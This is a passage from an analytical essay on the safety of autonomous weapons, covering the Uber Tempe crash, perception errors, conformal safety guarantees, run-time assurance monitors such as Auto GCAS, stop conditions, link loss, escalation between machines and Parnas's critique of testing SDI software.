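| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
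| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning the places where the car had already detected it. The software usually assigned the object a goal based on its label, so it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and therefore treated it as stationary.

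Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's tracking history and treated her as a new object. That history would have shown that she was walking across the road towards the car's lane. Even when a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software assigned a "vehicle" or "bicycle" the goal of travelling along the lane. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

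At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began.

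Braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and probably could have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

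Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

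The delay was a reasonable response to unreliable perception as long as an alert person was ready to brake. Uber's software therefore depended on the operator when her attention had probably drifted after many uneventful trips. Car makers still sell systems that depend on this kind of supervision. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two collisions involving Ford cars whose software steered and controlled speed while the driver was responsible for detecting hazards.

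Uber changed its software after the Tempe crash so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. It also removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied. Because the new version included other changes, the result does not show how much the tracking history alone contributed.

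### What carries over to weapons

The same tracking error could occur in a weapon wherever its software uses an object's label to predict what the object will do. Suppose the aircraft has recorded object 14 pushing earth around for ten minutes, which a troop carrier would not do. If the label then changes from "truck" to "armoured vehicle" and the software discards the object's history, it loses its best evidence that the vehicle is a bulldozer. The software could also lose evidence of a surrender if the tracker treats the two people beside a carrier as new objects, because it would lose the record that they climbed out with their hands up.

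A moving car keeps going unless something stops it, so doubt about an object is dangerous if the software responds by carrying on. Designers can make a weapon hold fire by default, and then an attack can be prevented if the software keeps changing how it classifies an object. A one-second delay before releasing a weapon gives the sensors more time, but the same delay before calling off an attack could kill the people in the minibus.

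The crash also does not provide an error rate for weapons or show that any weapon in service discards tracking history. However, some conditions are harder in war. Uber had mapped the route in detail, and its cars had driven it about 50,000 times. An army will rarely know a village that well, and its enemy may try to make the system change its labels.

The 2003 Tornado shootdown is a closer military parallel for the loss of information. The Patriot crew saw only an icon, so they got little of the information from the radar track that might have raised doubt.

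### When the plan changes what the sensors see

The errors described so far move from perception to planning and then to control. They can also feed back into perception, because the aircraft's movements determine what its sensors record next.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera has been knocked out of position. The robot overestimates how far an obstacle is from its route and plans a path that passes too close. As the robot turns to follow that path, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot keeps using its first estimate. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may also accept the path.

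At the farm, the planning layer might zoom the camera in on object 14 (the bulldozer) as soon as the detector labels it an "armoured vehicle", leaving the house and the lane out of view. The approach may also keep the aircraft on the side from which the bulldozer looks most like a carrier, so the detector repeats its mistake in every frame.

Software that counts those frames as separate evidence will become far too confident. Suppose each frame favours "armoured vehicle" over "bulldozer" by two to one, and the two were equally likely beforehand. After ten independent frames, the odds would be:

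> 2¹⁰ to 1 = 1,024 to 1

If one frame supports a confidence of 67 per cent, ten independent frames that agree support 99.9 per cent. But if all ten show the same misleading view, they are worth little more than one frame. The later frames then seem to confirm the early mistake, although they give the aircraft almost no new evidence.

Feedback also means tests on recorded data can mislead. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) studies a small wheeled robot that steers by its own estimate of where it is. An estimate that looks accurate on a fixed path may behave differently once the robot steers by it, because each error changes the robot's path and therefore its later measurements. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls the resulting loss of performance "Action Error". It is a kind of distribution shift caused by the system's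 own actions, so it can occur even when the weather, the terrain and the enemy have not changed.

Designers can break the loop by making the aircraft look for evidence against its first label. It could view the vehicle from the other side or use a sensor that does not share the camera's fault. The new evidence has to arrive in time to affect the attack.

### Separate modules or one trained model

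A more radical way to avoid losses at the boundaries between layers is to remove the boundaries. In an end-to-end system, engineers train one model to turn sensor signals directly into actions, with no list of objects in between. Most research on these systems comes from work on self-driving cars.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says end-to-end designs reduce compounded errors and lost information but are harder to interpret, which makes it more difficult to find faults and guarantee safety. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), engineers working with a modular design can trace an error to one module and replace that module without rebuilding the rest, but the modules may overlook context that later tasks need.

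In the Tempe crash, an end-to-end car might have braked for a shape moving into its lane without needing to decide whether it was a bicycle. If it had failed to brake, investigators would have had no record of changing labels and predicted paths to explain why. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the general point that without intermediate outputs, it is hard to find where an error began.

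Hybrid designs keep separate modules with outputs that people can read, but they pass richer data between the modules and train them together. This trains the perception module to preserve the information that the planning module uses.

| At the farm | Modular | End-to-end | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What planning can use | The list of objects | Anything the model has learned to extract from the signals | The list and richer data |
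| After a wrongful attack | Investigators can find the wrong label | They have the sensor data and the action | They have the label, but it may not explain the action |
| Correcting one fault | Replace a module and test its connections | Retrain and retest the whole model | Retrain the connected modules |

The hybrid's readable outputs may give false reassurance. The screen could show "bulldozer, 60 per cent" while hidden data led the planning module to attack. For a weapon, investigators and lawyers need evidence that changing the label would have changed the decision. Engineers can test this by altering the label and running the planning module again.

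End-to-end training can preserve the position of a raised arm in the data, but like any learned policy, the model will use that information only if its training gave weight to surrender. Until someone can reliably check whether it does, the modular design seems the better choice for a weapon near civilians, even if it performs somewhat worse on average, because it gives people more places to find and block an error.

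### Guarantees that cover perception and control

Some researchers are trying to pass uncertainty from one layer to the next in a form that supports a safety guarantee. Many use conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers. In a simple version, engineers measure a model's errors on 99 new examples and take the 90th smallest as a bound. The model's next error will fall within that bound at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the new case comes from the same conditions as the examples.

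In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an aircraft steering along a taxiway, using a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The perception software estimates the robot's distance from the centre line and its heading, which together give 15 possible states. The software passes on a set of states that should contain the true one, rather than a single state. A "shield" then allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

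At the farm, the set might be "armoured vehicle or bulldozer". The next layer would receive both possibilities, and the aircraft would hold fire because attacking a bulldozer is not allowed.

When Scarbro and colleagues required greater confidence, the sets grew and crashes became less likely, but the robot more often had no permitted action and got stuck. At the higher confidence settings, it completed its task less often than a version without conformal prediction.

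Their paper also proves a limit on how risk accumulates when perception is perfect and the system never gets stuck. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to *r* at each step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most:

> 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The strictest shield in the experiments allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step. Over 30 steps, the longest run considered, the formula guarantees only that the total risk is no more than about 96 per cent. The real risk may be much lower, but a useful guarantee over a long flight needs a very small risk limit at each step.

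Scarbro and colleagues do not prove that the guarantee holds when perception is imperfect. The shield changes the robot's actions, so the robot sees different images from those used to set the confidence level. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the process, but have not yet shown that this works. The calibration results in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) are similarly limited to the conditions that a particular controller produces, which another controller can change.

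Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, studied a system with a fixed controller and known equations of motion. They measured how perception errors varied with position, then calculated every place the vehicle could reach if the errors stayed within their bounds. One case was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. With a target confidence of 95 per cent, the calculated positions in their better results stayed just over 20 centimetres from the walls.

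That guarantee covered both perception and control, but only for five seconds of driving (50 steps). Most of the calculations took between 150 and 235 hours. Allowing the software to merge more of the possible paths cut the time to about 49 hours but reduced the guaranteed distance from the wall to 9 centimetres.

Related work deals with other parts of the problem:

- *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses bounds for a whole run, because errors can be linked from one step to the next.
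- *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) separates mistakes in estimating a situation from mistakes in the safety filter, so that rare mistakes in the estimate don't make the filter needlessly cautious.
- *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects perception before the controller uses it, but only for factors that experts have named in advance.

None of these methods removes the main difficulty at the farm. Engineers can define a collision with a wall exactly because the wall has coordinates, but to define a wrongful attack, the system would need to represent whether the crew have surrendered and whether the expected harm is excessive. A 95 per cent guarantee is also an average over many cases. If surrendering crews make up 1 per cent of those cases, the method could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its target. The guarantee also assumes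 that new cases resemble the old ones, and an enemy can break that assumption by changing tactics.

### Which errors the operator could catch

An operator can stop some errors from passing between layers, but only if some of her information comes from outside the layer that made the error.

| Error | Could she catch it? | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The software drops "bulldozer" as a possible label | Yes | The picture and time to study it |
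| A changed label erases the vehicle's history | Yes | A recording of the last few minutes |
| The approach turns the camera away from the lane | Sometimes | A camera she can point herself |
| A navigation error puts the farm inside the permitted area | Probably not | A position from a separate source |
| The software waits a second too long before an abort | No | A design that does not depend on her reaction |

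The operator is only a partly independent check on the detector, because fog that hides a vehicle's shape from the detector also hides it from her. If the screen draws a box marked "armoured vehicle" before she has looked, automation bias makes her more likely to accept the label even when it is wrong. Designers could show her the unmarked picture first and ask what she sees, which would take a few seconds per target.

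### Evidence that a design contains its errors

A design keeps an error contained if one layer can be wrong without the aircraft making a wrongful attack. Engineers can test this in simulation by changing a correct label to a wrong one, deleting an object's history or shifting the aircraft's recorded position, then counting how often the rest of the system still attacks. The planning team's test used only accurate lists, and this method would have exposed the assumption that they would always be accurate.

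They also need to run all the checks on the same cases and count how often they fail together. If each check misses 5 per cent of cases, the share that all of them miss could be anywhere from zero to 5 per cent. If the operator is one of the checks, her results should be included in the count, and she should be tested with the screen and the time she would have in actual use.

Recorded data can help test new software, as it did in Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, but only until the new software acts differently from the old. If the car brakes earlier, its sensors would record something that is not in the old data. The team therefore needs a simulator or a test range where the system's actions affect what its sensors detect next. The team should also count how often the aircraft holds fire on genuine targets, because a design that never attacks would pass every other part of the test.

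## Whether the machine can tell when to stop

Even a design that limits the effects of its own errors can begin an attack that is right at the time and becomes wrong seconds later. At the farm, every label is correct when the operator approves the attack, but a minibus then turns into the lane.

Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty of precautions to Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or the expected civilian harm excessive. That requirement has little effect unless someone or something is still watching. An operator with a camera might see the minibus. Without an operator, software would have to detect it and recognise that it affects the attack under way, while the weapon can still avoid causing harm.

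Lawyers disagree about whether software may decide for a commander when to stop an attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, set out two readings. Under the first, the law regulates effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make the evaluations. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) takes the second, stricter view and treats human assessments of the specific context as a legal requirement. Under either reading, a weapon that has lost contact can cancel an attack only if its onboard systems detect the reason to do so.

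The ICRC says a human supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or control. Software that replaces the supervisor needs close equivalents of all three.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers have a well-developed way to restrain a machine whose main software they cannot fully check. Run-time assurance places a simple, verified monitor between a complex controller and the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions, and a common one works like this:

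1. The complex controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts whether a verified fallback, such as hard braking, would still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it would, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If it wouldn't, the monitor switches to the fallback now, while the fallback still works.
5. The complex controller regains control once the danger has passed or a person has reset the system.

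The safe states are fewer than the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can save it. If the brakes can take *a* metres per second off the car's speed every second, and the wall is *d* metres away, the car is safe only while its speed *v* satisfies:

> *v* ≤ √(2 × *a* × *d*)

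With *a* = 10 and the wall 20 metres away, the limit is 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The monitor needs only the distance, the speed and the braking rate. If the car starts in a safe state and those three numbers are right, it never hits the wall, whatever the controller outputs. Engineers can therefore replace the neural network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and they warn that a monitor adds cost, complexity and new parts that can fail.

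### Ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

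Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started its recovery manoeuvre, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. On the F-16, the only manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. When the path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

The evidence for automatic ground collision avoidance is good. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, possibly because its figure is more recent.

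Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore studied when pilots diving at the ground felt they had to pull up. They concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery, by which point an alert pilot would already have acted.

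This problem was manageable because the ground is fixed and mapped, the time remaining can be calculated, and nobody disputes which side of the boundary the aircraft should be on.

### The monitors on the X-62A

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that machine-learning agents flew in mock dogfights, relied on a monitor that dates from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that the monitor tracks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study of a hypothetical formation-flying test, also has a pilot ready to take over at any moment. Both arrangements rely on a person in the cockpit as the last resort, and a weapon flying alone has no one there to take over.

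A newer monitor flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used it to supervise a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Their monitor blends the pilot's command with the fallback, a level turn away from the boundary, instead of switching abruptly:

> command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

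λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft nears the edge of its safe states, λ rises towards 1. The monitor completed all 14 test scenarios, although the aircraft briefly exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because its response was more complex than the equations predicted. Singletary and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on those equations, which leave out wind and treat the aircraft as a single point. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already used a related monitor to supervise a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

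An autonomous aircraft that attacks outside its permitted area is dangerous, and a monitor of this kind can probably keep it inside. Every limit in the flight tests was on a quantity that an instrument could measure.

### Why "still lawful" is harder to monitor

To monitor the attack at the farm in the same way, engineers would need a quantity that stays positive while the attack is lawful and reaches zero when it becomes unlawful. For a minimum altitude, that quantity is the aircraft's height minus the minimum. For proportionality, it would be the harm that the military advantage justifies minus the harm the attack is likely to do, and there is no agreed scale for the first of these. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers published between 2013 and 2023, reports that attempts to turn the law of war into software have mostly failed and that no practical method reproduces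 the judgement involved in proportionality. The great improvement in language models since then has not provided an agreed scale.

Surrender is harder to monitor than an aircraft's height. Physics limits how fast an aircraft can descend, so a monitor has time to react, but a crew can go from fighting to surrendering in a second, and no equation predicts when. A monitor that guarded against the worst case would have to assume that any crew might surrender just after the weapon left the aircraft, so it would never allow a release. Soldiers have the same problem once they have fired a shell. Designers of any weapon that takes time to reach its target have to accept that some attacks will become wrong too late to stop, and someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

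The monitor also needs its own information. Auto GCAS can save an unconscious pilot because the terrain map does not depend on what the pilot can see. A monitor at the farm would probably use the same camera and object list as the planning layer. If the list labels a bulldozer as an armoured vehicle, the monitor will accept the attack too, which is a common-cause failure.

Researchers on self-driving cars have tried to give the monitor separate eyes. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design in which the monitor has a simple obstacle detector of its own, using laser ranging. Geometry guarantees that this detector will find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least:

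> *k* × *x* + *b*

Here *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The detector establishes that something is there but not what it is, and the monitor can only respond with a full stop. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything solid. A weapon has to hit some objects and spare others, so detecting an object is much less help in deciding whether to stop.

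Safety standards normally bar a monitor from using the output of a learned model. Bansal and colleagues relax this rule under formally stated conditions. Their main example is a learned lane detector, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, so a mistake in one does not spread to the other. By the same reasoning, the monitor at the farm might take the line of the road from a learned model, but it could not use the label on object 14 to check that same label.

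Another feature of their design would suit a weapon. If a proposed action would break a limit, the monitor first sends that limit back to the complex software so that it can make a new plan. The monitor overrides the software with the fallback only if the new plan also fails. Over the farm, the weapon could then approach from another side instead of abandoning the attack.

### What the machine should do instead

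A monitor can only make a system as safe as the fallback it switches to. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a safe circle. Similarly, an aircraft that has not yet released its weapon can hold fire.

Holding fire is safe for the people in the minibus but may endanger others. A false stop can be fatal for a frigate's crew under missile attack, or at the farm for a friendly platoon that the carrier was about to fire on. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each mission as well as each weapon, and the right choice can change during the flight.

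After release, the harmless options disappear quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a munition can accelerate sideways at *a* = 10 metres per second squared. With *t* seconds left, it can move its point of impact by at most:

> ½ × *a* × *t*²

| Time left | Furthest shift |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 metres |
| 5 seconds | 125 metres |
| 3 seconds | 45 metres |
| 1 second | 5 metres |

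The house stands 30 metres from the vehicle. With ten seconds left, the munition could come down in an empty field, if someone had chosen the field beforehand and it was still empty. With three seconds left, it might miss the minibus and land beside the house. With one second left, it lands roughly where the aircraft aimed it. Blowing it up in the air would scatter fragments over the people below, and disarming it would still leave a heavy object falling at speed.

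Detecting the minibus therefore helps only if it happens well before impact. A designer can allow for later detection by choosing a slower or more manoeuvrable munition, but a slower one gives the target more time to escape or shoot back.

### When the radio link fails

When the link to an aircraft is lost, the operator loses her view and can no longer recall the aircraft. Designers have to decide in advance whether it should return, wait for the link to come back, or continue under the authority it already had. The aircraft cannot determine from the loss of signal alone whether a hill is blocking the link, the enemy is jamming it, or the commander is trying to cancel.

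| After the link fails | Usefulness | Safety for bystanders | Resistance to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission ends, but the army keeps the aircraft | High, if navigation still works | Poor: a jammer can send every aircraft home |
| Wait | The attack may resume, but fuel runs down | High while the fuel lasts | Partial: it outlasts brief jamming, but a circling aircraft is easier to shoot down |
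| Continue | The attack can go ahead | Falls as the commander's information ages | Strong |

Suppose the enemy jams 30 flights out of 100, each at the start of a two-hour search. If the aircraft return, the army loses 30 missions. If they continue, it loses none, but nobody can cancel those 30. The earlier farm example used an invented 2 per cent chance, every ten minutes, of a change that would make the commander withdraw her approval. At that rate, such a change would occur during about seven of the 30 searches. If the aircraft stopped attacking ten minutes after losing the link, it would occur while they could still attack in fewer than one of the 30, on average.

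Once an enemy learns that jamming sends the aircraft home, it has more reason to jam, and 30 flights in 100 may become 80. Armies under heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to let their aircraft continue, which is the least safe choice near civilians.

One compromise is to let the aircraft finish an attack on a target that a person has already picked, but not start new attacks. Terminal guidance in Ukraine works this way. This limits the danger to the last part of one approach, but it doesn't help an army that wants its aircraft to keep searching for targets.

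Another approach is to make the authority to attack expire. Under an ordinary recall system, the aircraft attacks unless it receives a stop order, so jamming that order lets the attack continue. Designers can reverse this by requiring a fresh permission every few minutes, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of the safety handle. The enemy can then disarm the aircraft by jamming for longer than the permission lasts. A longer permission protects better against jamming but leaves more time for a family to arrive while the aircraft can still attack. Directive 3000.09's rule about breaking off or asking an operator suggests some expiry, because a jammed aircraft cannot contact an operator.

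Landmines are an old example of authority to attack without an expiry, and they can kill long after the people who laid them have left. States first restricted victim-activated mines and later adopted a full ban on anti-personnel mines (ICRC, 2026). An autonomous aircraft runs out of fuel within hours or days, so the danger is much shorter, but it has the same cause.

### Machines that react to one another

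All of this concerns one machine and one monitor. Now suppose two countries patrol a border with autonomous aircraft. The first country's aircraft turn towards any unidentified aircraft for a closer look. The second country's treat such a turn as a threat and aim at the aircraft that made it. The first country's aircraft fire at anything that aims at them. Each country's rules might pass its own review, yet together they lead the first country's aircraft to fire within seconds of turning for a closer look, although nobody on either side chose to fight.

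Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let *r* be the average number of hostile acts that one hostile act provokes. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total, including the first act, is:

> 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *r* = 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the expected total keeps growing until someone steps in or the weapons run out. If each reaction takes five seconds and a commander needs two minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, 24 rounds will have passed. Neither country can measure *r* in peacetime, because it depends partly on the other's secret software. Cools and Maathuis add that the speed of these weapons and the low risk to their owners' soldiers may give each side a reason to strike first.

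Machines on the same side can also mislead each other. If one aircraft passes its label for object 14 to a second, and the second sends the label back as its own, the first may treat this as independent confirmation. Fallbacks can also cause problems when many machines use them at the same time. A single burst of jamming could send forty aircraft home through the same airspace, or stop forty defensive weapons at once.

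The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by US market regulators that September, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, before recovering most of the loss. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading. People still argue about the causes, and US prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market that day.

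The crash shows that programs which seem reasonable separately can together produce a result nobody wanted, but it is weak evidence about how often weapons would do this. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while aircraft need time to turn and carry few weapons. War is worse in other ways, because nobody can pause two armies or undo their attacks. The futures exchange could pause every buyer and seller because they all traded through it, and US stock exchanges now have three levels of such "circuit breakers". Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's trades afterwards. Rival states could still agree in advance on distances to keep or signals to respect, and a monitor could enforce such an agreement on its own side's aircraft.

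### Stop conditions that a machine can check

The engineers' best reply is that a monitor can stop an attack without deciding whether it is lawful. A commander approves an attack on certain assumptions about the place, time, target and what is nearby. The monitor can check the assumptions that an instrument can measure, and stop the attack when one fails. This leaves the legal judgement to the commander and makes the machine's task much easier.

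| Change at the farm | Stop condition | Would it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted time runs out | The clock passes the limit | Yes |
| A minibus turns into the lane | Anything new moves close to the target | Yes, if a sensor still covers the lane and there is time |
| The crew climb out with their hands up | New person-sized objects appear beside the target | Probably, but soldiers climbing out to fight would stop it too |
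| The vehicle was a bulldozer all along | Two different sensors disagree | Only if the bulldozer does not fool both |
| The carrier's column has left without it | None that is reliable | No |
| Medics began using the barn yesterday | None | No |

In the row about the surrendering crew, the monitor only has to detect that people have appeared who were not there when the commander gave her approval. It does not have to recognise a surrender, which the governor could not do. Soldiers could exploit this by standing next to their vehicles, so an army would have to forgo some lawful attacks, which may be acceptable in a village. The monitor would also have missed the surrender if the crew had already been standing outside when the aircraft first detected them.

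Each added condition brings false stops. If a monitor has *m* independent conditions and each wrongly stops a share *q* of sound attacks, the share that goes ahead is:

> (1 − *q*)^*m*

With ten conditions and a false-stop rate of 3 per cent each, only about 74 per cent of sound attacks go ahead. Crews who lose a quarter of their sound attacks may do what the fighter pilot predicted and switch the monitor off. Designers can combine or loosen conditions to reduce false stops, but the monitor may then miss a real reason to stop.

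To show that a set of stop conditions is sufficient for one kind of mission, an army would need to start from real attacks that someone cancelled, or that investigators later concluded someone should have cancelled. It could then count three things: how many of the reasons had a matching condition, how often the monitor detected the change, and how often it did so in time. If the conditions cover 80 per cent of the reasons, the monitor detects 95 per cent of those, and 90 per cent of the detections come early enough, the monitor stops:

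> 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 68 per cent

A better sensor could raise the second figure, but the largest loss here comes from reasons to stop that nobody turned into a condition. The army should test operators on the same incidents, because an operator who stops only half of them would be a worse safeguard than this monitor. It should also confirm that the fallback is harmless at every point in the flight where the monitor might trigger it. Once the weapon is in service, the army should record how often and why crews loosen or turn off a condition.

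## Whether testing can show that the system is safe to leave alone

A commander who wants to send the aircraft out with nobody watching has to decide before take-off whether its layers, checks and stop conditions work well enough. Cummings's proposal to certify weapons instead of supervising each attack requires the same decision. More than forty years ago, computer scientists argued about how far tests can support such a decision, over a weapon that was never built.

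### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, using sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. Software would have had to run most of the battle, because people would have had little time to step in.

David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on the programme's computing advisory panel. He resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the programme's software. He did not object to weapons work in general.

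Parnas's main reason was that nobody could rehearse the attack. He said no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests in conditions close to battle, and faults still appeared in combat.

The Soviet Union could make this worse by changing some characteristics of its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Programmers have to make assumptions about those characteristics to decide how the software will recognise targets and filter out noise. There would also be no chance to repair the software, because a nuclear exchange would be over in an hour or so. Parnas had seen military software become reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the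 walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

These reasons rested on a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an analogue circuit working within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can infer a lot from a few measurements. In a program, a tiny change can produce completely different behaviour. Most neural networks are continuous in the mathematical sense, but adversarial inputs show that a small change to a picture can still change the label a network gives it.

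### The replies, and what is left of the argument

The panel's remaining members answered in December with the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which conceded that the system could never have a full-scale test short of war. But nobody could fully test America's nuclear missiles either, and planners trusted them because each missile worked or failed separately. If one type hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect roughly the same proportion to hit in a war. The panel therefore wanted a loosely coordinated defence, whose parts engineers could test one at a time. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in certain cases.

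The panel also wanted extensive simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* went further, arguing that simulated attacks would be realistic tests because a computer cannot distinguish them from real ones. That is true, but a simulated attack includes only what its programmers anticipated, and Parnas was worried that the Soviet Union might do something they had not.

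Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, debated Parnas at MIT in 1985. In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) reviewed the debate for use in teaching and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas's argument. In Bowyer's admittedly simplified summary, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the feasibility of fully trustworthy software for the shield "may never be entirely demonstrable".

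The aircraft over the farm is a much smaller system than a missile shield, and not all of Parnas's reasons apply to it.

| Parnas's reason | Does it apply to the aircraft? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can rehearse the real event | Partly. An army can fly the aircraft over a range as often as it likes, but it can't stage a real village at war |
| The enemy's behaviour is unknown | Yes |
| There is no time to repair the software | Mostly not. Engineers can correct it between flights, over months or years |
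| Nobody can fully specify correct behaviour | Yes, and more so, because there is no agreed formula for excessive harm |
| The software is too large to analyse | Partly. A simple monitor may be small enough, but a large trained model is not |

The panel's comparison with nuclear missiles is also weaker for aircraft that share one trained model. A mechanical fault in one aircraft doesn't affect the others, but if the model mistakes a certain bulldozer for a troop carrier, all the aircraft will probably make the same mistake.

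### The rule of three

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials, each of which gives the weapon a chance to make a wrongful attack, and it makes none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set that chance to 5 per cent:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

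> *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

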